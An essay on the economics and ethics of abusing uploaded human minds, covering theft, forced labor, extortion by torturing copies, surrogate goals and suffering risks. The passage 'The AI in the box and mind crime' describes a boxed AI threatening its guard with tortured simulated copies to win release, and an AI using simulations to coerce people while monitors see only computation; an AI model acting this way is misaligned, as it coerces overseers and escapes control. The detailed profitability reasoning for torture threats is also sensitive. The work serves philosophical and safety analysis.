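Suppose a group of copies spends 30 million on training one of its members in an obscure branch of tax law and expects to sell 15 million hours of her work. To recover the training cost, it has to add 2.00 to the ordinary wage of 1.10 and charge 3.10 an hour. Someone who steals her can charge 3.00 and still make 1.85 an hour after paying for hardware and guards. If the thief runs a hundred instances around the clock, restarting each from a rested state, he sells 876,000 hours in a year and makes about 1.6 million.

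Her group could drive him out by cutting its price to 1.12, below the 1.15 he spends, but it would then never recover most of the 30 million. The thief would also prefer to avoid a price war, so he has a reason to keep his operation small and sell quietly to customers who don't ask questions. A victim might not notice a theft on that scale. The damage could still be large, because investors who expected thefts would pay for less training.

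The reward for stealing a worker therefore depends heavily on how many legitimate copies of her exist. If a billion copies share the cost of training, that cost adds almost nothing to the price of their labor, so a thief gains almost nothing by avoiding it. Workers with unusual skills and few copies are most at risk, at least from thieves who want to sell their labor.

### Caplan's case for widespread slavery

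Caplan expects that "a large majority" of emulations would in effect be slaves, with little human personality. He reasons that people feel sympathy mainly for other humans, a little for animals and hardly at all for machines, and he doubts that legal systems would treat emulations any better than voters would. In a later post he guessed that people would treat emulations worse than they treat mammals, and more like characters in a video game.

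The people who made the first emulations would also choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, they would follow their own interests. Hanson himself gave some grounds for this worry in a mailing-list message sixteen years before the debate. He argued that most of the first uploads would be corporate projects, because running uploads would become profitable well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves by a method that left the brain intact (Hanson 2000).

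Caplan's most original point is about information. He thinks owners of human slaves held back from harsher treatment partly because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everybody below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. With emulations, he could make a few dozen copies, tell them that their lives depended on the result, and see what they achieved. He would then know what every other copy could do, and could threaten to hurt any that fell short. (A copy who guessed that her score would become the quota for thousands of others might hold back, but she would be risking her life to do it.)

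Caplan adds that docile minds are the most profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. Slave owners once sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", and he thinks owners of uploaded minds could get the same result faster by choosing docile people to scan. He sees little reason to expect a later rebellion, since owners would keep choosing docile minds.

Caplan also thinks that emulations wouldn't be conscious, so he regards this future as a very good one, with rich humans and no suffering. A reader on Econlib (2016), the economics site that carried his posts, objected that torturing workers to discover their ability makes no sense unless they can feel it. Caplan doesn't need that assumption, because an emulation that feels nothing but behaves exactly like its original will still work harder under threat. But if he is wrong about consciousness, the emulations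 in his argument would suffer, and the future he describes would be a catastrophe.

### Hanson's reply from history

Hanson answered the point about sympathy with a survey that *Science* published in 2007. It asked 2,400 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. A single factor, which covered capacities such as pain, fear and joy, explained 88% of the variation, and people wanted to avoid harming the characters who scored high on it. The robot scored low, which Hanson attributes to people's doubts that robots feel pain or have personalities. He expects that an articulate emulation could overcome those doubts. He offered to bet $10,000 on the result of a larger survey, but Caplan declined, saying that survey answers wouldn't predict much about what people do.

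Caplan has a point, since people have enslaved others who could plainly speak and suffer. But Hanson notes in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias that the first scans would destroy the brain. Few people would volunteer for this unless they expected decent treatment, and scanning anyone else would mean killing them against their will. This makes mass slavery from the start less likely, but it doesn't protect volunteers whose expectations turn out to be wrong, or anyone whose file is later stolen.

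Hanson's main reply is about productivity. In *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, he treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate rights, which owners have historically combined in four ways:

- Under full control, the owner directs nearly everything and uses pain freely, as on galleys, in mines and on cotton plantations.
- Under mixed control, the slave decides many details, rarely suffers deliberate pain, and keeps some income or status. Owners used this more for domestic slaves and for complex work.
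- Under debt, the person owes a fixed sum or a share of income but mostly chooses her own job and home.
- Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the slave or her associates, often in exchange for a debt.

Hanson thinks full control works badly for jobs that require judgment, initiative or persuasion, because the worker can do them poorly without the owner noticing. He expects most emulated work to be of this kind. Mixed control and debt suit such work better, but they resemble arrangements that free people accept, so he sees little extra profit in imposing them by force. An emulation short of money could also run more slowly, and so more cheaply, without giving up her freedom.

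Caplan thinks this evidence comes mostly from workers who could quit. In an exchange about the book, Hanson wrote that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labor. Caplan answered with the Soviet nuclear program, whose leading scientists worked under the threat of death, couldn't leave, and built a bomb quickly. The case shows that people can do creative work under threat, but it is weak evidence that the threat made them productive, because Stalin also gave the scientists money and prestige, and many of them believed their country needed the weapon.

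Hanson also argues, in *My Caplan Turing Test* on Overcoming Bias, that owners would put docility ahead of every other quality only if rebellion were common and expensive, in which case slaves would be a poor investment compared with free workers. Owners who chose extremely docile minds to prevent rebellion, he says, would probably lose some of the creativity and initiative that make the best workers valuable. He points out that a few actors, athletes and writers already supply the whole world, and that nobody chose them for their obedience.

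Much of the debate depends on Caplan's assumption that emulations would behave like robots. When Hanson challenged him to check random pages of the book, Caplan judged 80% of the claims he picked to be wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted 63%, and estimated that it would have been 31% without that assumption.

### Corrections to the history

Hanson based his account of slavery on what he called a quick review of the literature, which the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, considered a bit too hasty. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the US South, which is close to the share for the whole United States. The share in the South ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also written that white men fathered only 1 to 2% of slave babies. Bradley Hansen replied that nobody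 knows the number and that up to 10% of former slaves told interviewers their father was white. Hanson had listed indentured servitude as a way of selling oneself into slavery for a time, but Bradley Hansen knew of no historian who regards the two as equivalent.

The figures for the South weaken Hanson's argument that slavery has usually been a minor arrangement. Where the law allowed slavery and a crop suited it, slaves could make up more than half of a state's population. Bradley Hansen's correction about finance may matter even more. Hanson had wondered whether plantation owners failed to convert slaves into debtors because credit markets worked badly, but Bradley Hansen pointed out that Southern credit markets were well developed and financed the purchase of slaves. If so, owners had access to credit and still preferred full control. This fits Hanson's other explanation, that plantations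 got more work out of people by threatening them, but it is also a reason to doubt that future owners would settle for debt.

### One slave could fill an industry

Both economists rely on evidence about large numbers of people, most of whom an owner couldn't choose or duplicate. Hanson explains that slaves came mostly from war, and their numbers usually dwindled between wars because raising children took too long to repay the cost. So slavery was rare partly because slaves were hard to get. An owner of emulations needs neither war nor children, and Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal and even one productive emulation became a slave, "copies of it could fill a whole slave sector".

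Suppose only one person in 10,000 does first-rate legal work under threat. A Roman who bought fifty slaves probably would not have found one among them, and a historian studying the average Roman slave would correctly conclude that threats rarely produce good lawyers. But an owner of 100,000 scans could expect to find about ten such people, and he would need only one to copy. He could learn almost nothing about that worker from the average. This strengthens Caplan's argument, because the Soviet scientists he cites don't have to be typical.

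Copying helps employers of free workers equally, however. They can also search for the best person and duplicate her, and she may be happy to do the work for 1.10. At that wage, the owner's best slave costs more to keep than the best volunteer costs to hire. Slavery has the advantage only where volunteers are scarce, which could happen because few people have the skill, because the law limits copying, or because almost nobody would agree to do the work, such as defrauding her own friends.

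The cost of guarding each copy could also fall as the number of copies grows. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that an owner could raise one emulation in a brutally punishing environment and then copy her, so that every copy feared a punishment he no longer had to carry out. If that cut guarding from 0.15 to 0.02 an hour, the owner would make 0.08 an hour per copy even at a wage of 1.10, or 80,000 an hour from a million copies. The profit would disappear if fear made the copies more than about 7% less productive than free workers, which seems quite likely in complex jobs. On Econlib, a man who had employed a prisoner on work release said the prisoner became more productive once he was free, because as a prisoner he couldn't risk disagreeing with his boss.

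The argument about motivation assumes that the slave knows she is enslaved. A thief with a copy of the surgeon's mind, saved on a morning when she was rested, could run it in a simulation of her usual office, give her a plausible case to review, and delete her that evening. She would work as hard as usual because she would believe it was an ordinary workday. The thief would need a convincing simulation, but no threats and few guards. Human slavery offers no good precedent for this, so we can learn little about it from Hanson's historical argument or Caplan's argument about incentives.

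The deception would work best for short tasks that need no outside contact, and Hanson expects much of spurs' work to be like this. A lawyer who had to phone a client or look up last week's ruling might notice that something was wrong. Hanson thinks emulations could usually verify the identity of the people they deal with. An emulation who insisted on such a check before starting work would be harder to exploit, unless the thief could fake the check.

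### What the models assume

Hanson's calculation covers people who own slaves for profit, but not owners who want somebody to dominate or governments that value obedience more than output. Caplan says that Soviet and Nazi labor camps had low productivity because their main aim was to crush enemies. An owner like that would keep paying 1.15 for work worth 1.10. Alexander writes in Slate Star Codex that an employer's control over a worker's reward centers would be worse than slavery, though this depends on how precisely anyone could edit a mind.

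Low profits would reduce the share of emulations in slavery, but the number could still be large. Overcoming Bias estimates that about 0.3% of people today are in slavery, mostly through debt. In a population of a trillion emulations, the same share would be three billion.

The prices in these examples are hypothetical. Nobody knows what it would cost to run or guard a human emulation, and small differences matter: when the free wage is 1.10, raising the guarding cost from 0.09 to 0.11 makes forced labor unprofitable. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation partly because they are easier to analyze. According to Slate Star Codex, he expects his analysis to be useful for understanding about at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and about at least 10% when he allows for the chance that they don't. The models are therefore more useful for identifying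 what would make theft profitable than for predicting how much of it there would be.

The assumption that now looks weakest is that emulations would arrive while human labor was still in demand. Hanson told io9 that, at the pace AI researchers had described to him, machines would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas of AI. AI systems now do a good deal of programming and office work, while emulation of even a mouse is a long way off. If software can review a contract for less than it costs to run an emulated lawyer, nobody can profit from stealing her to review contracts, however little it costs to guard her. She would still be worth stealing for what she knows or for ransom.

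## Game theory of threats to torture copies

A thief who holds an emulation for ransom makes money because someone else fears what he will do to her. He can make three kinds of threat, depending on whom he copies and whom he wants to frighten.

Someone who has copied an uploaded mind can threaten the original. Suppose he has a copy of a surgeon and writes to the original, who is running safely on another host, that he will torture the copy unless she pays. She would not feel the torture, so her answer depends on whether she regards the copy as herself, as something like a twin, or as a stranger who shares her memories.

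A thief can also threaten people who love the person he copied. A surgeon who guards her own mind file perfectly can still be exposed if her father left his with a careless host. The same stolen file lets the thief threaten the father's widow, his other children and his old friends, and torturing the copy once punishes everyone who refused to pay. However, each of them has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, and the surgeon gains little by paying if the thief tortures the copy anyway because her brother refused.

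A threatener can also create new minds in order to hurt them. This requires only hardware and a working emulation, such as one that the person it was copied from released for public use. He can then threaten anyone who cares about strangers, including charities and governments, and they can't protect themselves by guarding files.

All these threats work best on people who take the suffering of emulations seriously, and they fail against a target who, like Caplan, is sure that emulations feel nothing.

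### When a threat pays

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that threats are hard to believe because the person making one says he will do something he would rather not do when the time comes. If a thief steals a copy of a surgeon and she refuses to pay, torturing the copy earns him nothing, uses hardware time and carries some risk of arrest, so she may conclude that he is bluffing. He can make the threat more believable by staking his reputation on it, by handing the torture to a program he can't stop, or by splitting it into small steps. An hour of torture for each day she delays takes little hardware time and adds little risk, and it shows her that he is willing to continue.

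Suppose the thief demands an amount D from each target, a share p of the targets pay, and he carries out the threat against the rest at a cost of C each. His expected gain per target is pD − (1 − p)C, so he breaks even when p = C/(C + D). In the table, D is 100.

| Cost of carrying out one threat | Expected gain per target if one in ten pays | Share of payers at which he breaks even |
|---|---|---|
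| 20 | 10 − 18 = −8 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 10 − 4.5 = +5.5 | 1 in 21 |
| 1 | 10 − 0.9 = +9.1 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.01 | 10 − 0.009 = about +10 | 1 in 10,001 |

Refusing to pay deters extortion less as torture gets cheaper. Suppose an extorter demands 100 from each target and carries out the threat whenever one refuses. If carrying out a threat costs 20, extortion loses money when nine in ten targets refuse. If it costs 1, extortion still makes a tiny profit when 99 in 100 refuse.

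Low costs also make the threat more believable, because bluffing saves the thief only 0.9 per target in the cheap case, compared with 18 in the expensive one. At a cost of 1 each, carrying out the threat against a hundred people who refused pays for itself if the news persuades one more person to pay.

The formula leaves out what the thief spends before he carries out any threat, such as the cost of stealing the file, finding the target and hiding from the police. If that comes to 12 per target, he loses 2 on each even when torture is free. Better file security raises this cost, though not for a thief who creates new minds.

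An extortionist can prove that he holds a copy of the target by having it answer a private question. But he could fake a recording of torture without running the copy, and he can't prove that he deleted the file after she paid. Schelling noted that a threat needs a believable promise to stop if the target complies. A target who expects more demands has much less reason to pay.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

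The surgeon might decide not to care what happens to a copy. Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) gives a reason this may not protect her. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, even as he reads this message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the force never misleads anyone.

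In Adam Elga's "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief", Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, with experiences indistinguishable from his own, and will torture it unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil has no sympathy for duplicates. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway, because he can't tell whether he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate and ought to give the two possibilities equal probability.

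In Elga's argument for equal probability, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads while a man called Al sleeps. Whatever the result, they duplicate him, and the two wake up in states that neither could tell apart. Let a be the probability that Al, on waking, should give to being Al. The coin has no bearing on who he is, so the probability of "heads, and I am Al" is 0.1a, and the probability of "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − a). Elga claims that if Al learned that one of these two combinations was true, he should still give heads a probability of 10%. This requires 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1, so a = 1/2.

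To defend the claim, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga says the person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because someone was going to wake up with the same experience however it landed. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be sure the coin had landed heads, but the duplicate would be just as sure after tails.

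The algebra is correct, so critics have attacked the premises. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) calls the argument circular, because Elga can justify his verdict on his third thought experiment only by assuming equal probability from the start. By the formula above, someone who was 90% sure of being Al would put heads at 50% when he learned that one of the two combinations held. This is a mistake only if his memories tell him nothing about who he is, which is the point in dispute. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson, 2005) objects that principles like Elga's confuse risk, where a person knows the odds, with uncertainty, where he doesn't, and that they lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

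The threat can still work if Dr. Evil thinks he is probably not the duplicate. Suppose he gives probability d to being the duplicate, and let L and T measure how bad it would be for him to lose his plan and to be tortured. He should surrender when dT is greater than (1 − d)L. At even odds, the torture has to be worse than losing the plan. If a critic persuades him that the chance is only 10%, the torture has to be more than nine times as bad, and an extortionist may be able to make it that bad.

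More duplicates make the threat stronger. If there are n duplicates and Dr. Evil is equally likely to be any of them or the original, he should surrender if nT is greater than L, where T is the badness of the torture and L is the original's loss from surrendering. With enough duplicates, even the threat of a mild punishment is sufficient. He could protect himself in advance by keeping m brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and each facing torture if it ever surrendered. He should then surrender only if nT is greater than L + mT. The force threatening him could respond by making more duplicates, and Dr. Evil by adding more brains. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

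A real extortionist may well be lying. Suppose the surgeon gives a message like this a 1% chance of being true, however many copies it mentions. Her chance of being a copy then stays below 1%, even if the thief claims to have ten million. He can compensate only by threatening worse torture, which at 1% would have to be about 99 times as bad for her as giving up what he wants.

Uploading would make the duplication in Elga's story much easier. The force had to build a second battlestation, but a host could fork an emulation and give both instances the same input. Rewinding an emulation creates the same uncertainty about time. Elga describes a man called O'Leary who wakes at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first awakening, and so can't tell which awakening he is in. Similarly, a prisoner who knows that her interrogator can rewind her can't tell whether a question that seems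 to be the first really is.

### The AI in the box and mind crime

In Stuart Armstrong's *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, the extortionist is an AI on an isolated computer. It asks its guard, Dave, to let it out, and threatens to create several million conscious copies of him if he refuses. It will put every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and if a copy refuses, torture it for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

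Dave has better answers to the threat than Dr. Evil does. The AI threatening Dave has every reason to lie, while the Philosophy Defense Force, which threatens Dr. Evil, never does. The AI would also need a detailed model of Dave's brain to copy him, and it couldn't get one from a typed conversation. This second answer fails if Dave is himself an emulation or if the AI can get a scan of him.

Dave could also reason about his policy, which would help even if the AI really could copy him. The AI benefits only if the real Dave gives in, because a simulated Dave can't release it. An AI that can model him well enough to copy him can also predict whether he will refuse, and it gains nothing by copying someone who always refuses. He would therefore do best to decide beforehand to refuse, and to switch the machine off at the first such threat.

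Whether Dave should open the box depends on an unsettled question in decision theory. If he should choose the act that is best for the person he probably is, and he believes the AI, he should open it, because he is almost certainly a copy. If he should instead choose the policy that works best for everyone in his position, as updateless decision theory recommends, he should refuse.

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term "mind crime" for an AI's mistreatment of conscious minds that exist only in its own computations. This could happen without malice if, for example, an AI simulated many people in detail to study human psychology and then deleted them. Bostrom also suggests that an AI could threaten to mistreat simulated minds, or offer to reward them, to influence people outside. It could create simulations to make outsiders unsure whether they were simulated themselves.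 An AI that could build the minds from scratch wouldn't need to steal any, and people monitoring the machine might notice only heavy computation. This argument is about what would be possible, and it assumes that a simulated mind can suffer.

### Committing never to pay

A thief would gain nothing by threatening the surgeon if he knew she would never pay. She could commit herself by placing her money with trustees who cannot release it for a ransom. Italy did something similar in 1991, when it began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families.

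Her commitment not to pay protects her only if the thief knows about it. If he writes to thousands of people and can't tell her from the one in ten who pays, he will torture her copy along with the rest.

An extortionist could test a stolen copy to predict whether its original would pay. He can start the copy, let it believe that it is the original, deliver the threat and see whether it pays. Suppose he tests copies of 100 people and ten give in. If he threatens only those ten people, he can collect 1,000 and torture nobody. If he threatened all 100 without testing, he would lose 800, because carrying out the threat against each of the 90 who refused would cost him 20. Testing therefore makes extortion profitable even where torture is expensive, but it also gives him a reason to leave alone people who would refuse. He can repeat the test as often as an interrogator could, so a victim's resolve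 has to hold through every attempt, and every tested copy experiences the fear.

The thief can also commit himself. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each client prefers a different time, but both would accept a third. If each client expects the other's assistant to give way, both order their own assistants to insist, and the meeting never happens. Similarly, the surgeon might commit never to pay at the same time as the thief commits to torture the copy of anyone who refuses. Each could have had good reasons to expect the other to back down.

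Tobias Baumann, who writes about suffering risks, points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) that a commitment never to give in to threats makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to punish people for making it. They would do this by harming whatever those people care about most. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive, and he thinks such commitments might still be valuable.

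### Surrogate goals

Baumann's own proposal changes what the thief threatens but leaves his prospects roughly the same. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named it a year later, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar. In Baumann's example, Alice makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the sphere he makes is harmless.

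For a stolen emulation, the surrogate goal could be to prevent wasted computing. The surgeon would come to care as much about the thief running a meaningless calculation as about him torturing her copy for the same length of time on the same machine. Carrying out either threat costs him 1, so if one target in ten still pays, he expects to gain 9.1 per target either way and has no reason to prefer torture.

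The equal costs matter because Baumann wants a surrogate to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If torturing an emulation were a crime and the risk of prison were as bad for the thief as losing 10, threatening torture would earn him 10 − 0.9 × 11 = 0.1 per target. Threatening to run the meaningless calculation, which is legal, would earn him 9.1, so the surrogate would make extortion much more profitable. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes harder or easier to threaten whenever the original does, but he concedes that this is difficult.

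The thief may also know better than the surgeon how much carrying out each threat would harm him, for example by damaging his reputation. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this situation. To be safe, the surgeon can make the surrogate a more attractive target, but this invites more threats. Surrogate goals don't help against a thief who enjoys cruelty, because he would choose torture even if running the calculation harmed him less.

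The surgeon also has to convince the thief that the goal is real. This is difficult, according to Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, because people infer what others value from what they do. A good surrogate goal shouldn't affect her ordinary life, so her behavior wouldn't show that she has it. A copy stolen before she adopted the goal would even be evidence that she doesn't have it.

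Yudkowsky thinks the idea undermines itself, because once Alice truly hates the sphere, she has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate or to get rid of it. Baumann answers that she could also make herself value keeping her new goals. But he doubts that humans can change their goals deliberately and considers AI systems better candidates. An uploaded person might give the surrogate goal to an AI agent that negotiates for her.

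*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tested ways of giving language models surrogate goals. It used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same, and measured whether an agent gave in to both equally often. Instructing the model to treat the two threats alike worked poorly. Training it on examples worked best, followed closely by a procedure with three prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and one to answer the rewritten version. The third prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, so they can't influence the decision.

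The three-prompt procedure had the smallest side effects, changing the models' behavior by 1 to 5% in situations that involved burning money but no threat, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were at least two years old when the paper appeared, so newer ones may do better. The agents could only give in or refuse, and the experiment didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

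### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the players would have played.

In their main example, two countries claim the same desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to send an army. If both send one, they fight a devastating war. The governments can't predict what the representatives will do, but they can agree to instruct them to send unarmed leaders instead of armies and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war. The representatives face the same choices with the same rewards, so the leaders should clash exactly when the armies would have fought, but nobody dies.

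Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such an agreement makes neither side worse off if representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and play games with the same structure in the same way. The result doesn't depend on an estimate of the chance of war. They also prove that deciding whether a game has an improvement of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. Mathematics can't establish that representatives will behave as the proof assumes, and the language models that received only a simple instruction didn't treat equivalent threats alike.

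Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use payments to create more safe Pareto improvements. In one version of Chicken, their agreement replaces every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −2, the loser's payoff rises from 1 to 3, and the winner's stays at 5. The drivers' incentives haven't changed, so they should drive as before.

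They also prove that if the players can sell an outsider a contract tied to the result, a safe improvement exists in almost every game in which one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. A ransom fits this description because torture leaves both the thief and the target worse off, but the outsider would be investing in extortion.

The larger obstacle is that the deal has to bind both sides, and no court will enforce a thief's promise to run a calculation instead of torturing a copy. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) is about commitments that others can verify afterwards, such as disarmament, where inspectors can count scrapped missiles. Inspectors can't count the copies of an uploaded mind or find out what a hidden server has run.

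DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who do estimate the odds and act through programs that can read each other's code. The programs can renegotiate whenever they would otherwise reach a wasteful result. If the players are sure that nobody will punish an offer to renegotiate, and a few similar conditions hold, each does at least as well by using a program that renegotiates. Each can also secure at least the lowest payoff he could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In a ransom, the target's worst such outcome is paying the thief 100, so the guarantee would spare the copy, but the target might still have to pay.

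### Bargaining norms

Two sides may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that one side can accept whichever improvement the other demands, or that both may settle on an obvious choice, such as a symmetric one. A symmetric choice is plausible for two similar countries, but a thief and his victim have no obvious symmetry.

A norm against giving in to threats would need a way to recognise them, and Baumann notes that threats are hard to separate from ordinary trade. A host who stops running a customer because she hasn't paid is saving money, and he would do the same if she were unable to pay. If he instead spends extra money on hurting her, he does so only because he hopes somebody will pay him to stop. Many cases would be less clear, such as when a host slows a customer down until she accepts a higher price.

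Even a clear norm against paying would work only if almost everyone followed it. When each threat costs 1 to carry out, the share of people who pay must stay below one in 101, and when it costs 0.01, below one in 10,001. Nobody has proved that self-interested strangers would reach such a norm or keep to it, and most people would excuse a daughter who broke it to save her father.

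## How suffering-risk arguments count fast and copied suffering

The surgeon fears for one copy of herself, but hardware that can run one tortured copy can usually run more. Several people who study this kind of extortion care mainly about the total amount of suffering. They worry about suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Whether the abuse of uploaded minds could reach that scale depends on where the threshold is set and on how to count the suffering of minds that run very fast or exist in thousands of copies.

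### What counts as a suffering risk

Brian Tomasik more or less coined the term "suffering risk" in 2013, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. Althaus and Gloor thought that people who discussed humanity's future paid too much attention to extinction. Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its potential, which puts an empty future and a hellish one in the same category.

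Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define s-risks as risks of severe suffering that would, in total, far exceed all the suffering in the Earth's history. Althaus and Gloor later revised their essay to compare s-risks instead with the suffering that we should expect in the future and could do something about. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now. He therefore doesn't count factory farming, although farmers slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals in 2012.

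An event can be an s-risk without making the future bad overall. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Sotala and Gloor call this an astronomical suffering outcome, because the unhappy are a tiny fraction of a huge population. They call it a net suffering outcome if people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time, and a pan-generational net suffering outcome if this is true across all the lives that will ever exist.

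A single criminal would find it hard to cause any of these. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever lived. If they lived for 30 years on average and spent 1% of that time in severe suffering (the 1% is a guess), humans have suffered severely for about 35 billion years. Including animals would make the total far larger. A thief who tortured one copy of the surgeon for a thousand subjective years would commit a monstrous crime, but would cause only a tiny fraction of that much suffering.

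Sotala and Gloor derive astronomical amounts of suffering from population size. They cite an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of those minds were in hell, there would be ten trillion victims, about 85 times the number of people who have ever lived. In a population that large, abuse could be extremely rare and still be an s-risk.

### Where the abuse of uploads fits

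Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. An s-risk is incidental if the suffering is a by-product of something people want for other reasons, such as cheap production, information or entertainment. It is agential if someone intends the harm, whether out of sadism, hatred of another group, vengeance or a wish to make a threat. It is natural if it happens without any powerful agent, as with the suffering of wild animals.

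An owner who works an emulated lawyer without rest because that is cheapest contributes to an incidental risk. So does an interrogator who frightens 500 instances to learn one name. Incidental suffering might not require slavery. In a passage that Sotala and Gloor cite, Bostrom points out that nobody can be sure happy workers are the most productive. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break will come in 49 years, when she dies. Hanson expects most emulations to find their lives good. Sotala and Gloor reply that he is relying on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

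Agential risks include both extortion and cruelty for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor think a future society might keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them. Emulation would make that easy, since an emulated prisoner doesn't age and a host could restart her whenever she died. They also note that many societies have treated public cruelty as entertainment, and that some people today are so determined to hurt others that they die doing it.

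Forced labor is harder to classify. An owner who hurts slow workers intends their pain, as an extortionist does, but unlike a sadist, he would stop if he found a cheaper way to make them work. Sotala and Gloor quote a writer named West, who thinks people are "not evil, just lazy" and that factory farming would end if growing meat from cells became cheaper. By the same reasoning, cheap software could end forced labor by emulations, but not sadism or extortion. West concedes that the same taste for convenience could fill computer games with characters who really suffer.

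Natural s-risks have no real counterpart among uploaded minds, because somebody has to build and power the hardware. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying kind, since there is no sign that life, let alone suffering, is common in the universe.

### Fast minds

If a host ran a million copies of one person at 1,000 times normal speed for one calendar year, the copies would live through a billion subjective years in total. If they were tortured throughout, that would be about 3% of the 35 billion years guessed at above.

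This makes speed look like a way to multiply suffering, but a fast emulation also needs more hardware. The total is the number of instances, times their speed, times how long they run. On Hanson's assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed, the hardware bill is the same product. A host with enough hardware to run a billion instances at normal speed could use it in any of these ways:

| Instances | Speed | Subjective years lived per calendar year, all instances together | Calendar time for each instance to live through 50 years |
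|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Normal | 1 billion | 50 years |
| 1 million | 1,000 times normal | 1 billion | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 times normal | 1 billion | 26 minutes |

Running a mind faster therefore adds no suffering per unit of computing. At the highest speeds, it probably reduces suffering per unit, since each further increase in speed should cost more as hardware approaches its physical limits, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*.

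Speed changes how long each victim suffers before help arrives. If the police find the server after 18 days, a billion instances running at normal speed have each suffered for 18 days, while a million instances running at 1,000 times that speed have each suffered for about 50 subjective years. The total is about 50 million subjective years in both cases, but anyone who thinks that suffering gets worse the more of it falls on one person should find the fast case much worse.

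Speed also helps a torturer who wants to inflict torture of a fixed subjective length. A thousand subjective years would take a thousand calendar years at normal speed, which gives the authorities plenty of time to find the machine. At a million times normal speed, it would take less than nine hours. Both versions would use the same total computation, but the fast one would need a million times as much hardware at once.

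Hardware is the main limit on the number of instances. At the crude estimate of one to three petabytes of memory each, a million instances would need one to three zettabytes. Copies of one person could share some of that memory because they start with the same wiring, but each would need its own record of its neural activity and of everything it had learned since the split. Only a very large organisation could run a million instances unless hardware became much cheaper.

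The arithmetic also assumes that a subjective year of pain counts as a year, however little calendar time it takes. Shulman and Bostrom think this is the right measure for a digital mind. Measuring pain by calendar time instead gives odd results. If an emulation with a one-hour migraine were run at a thousandth of normal speed, she would be in pain for about 42 calendar days but would experience the same hour. It is hard to believe that slowing her down would make her migraine a thousand times worse.

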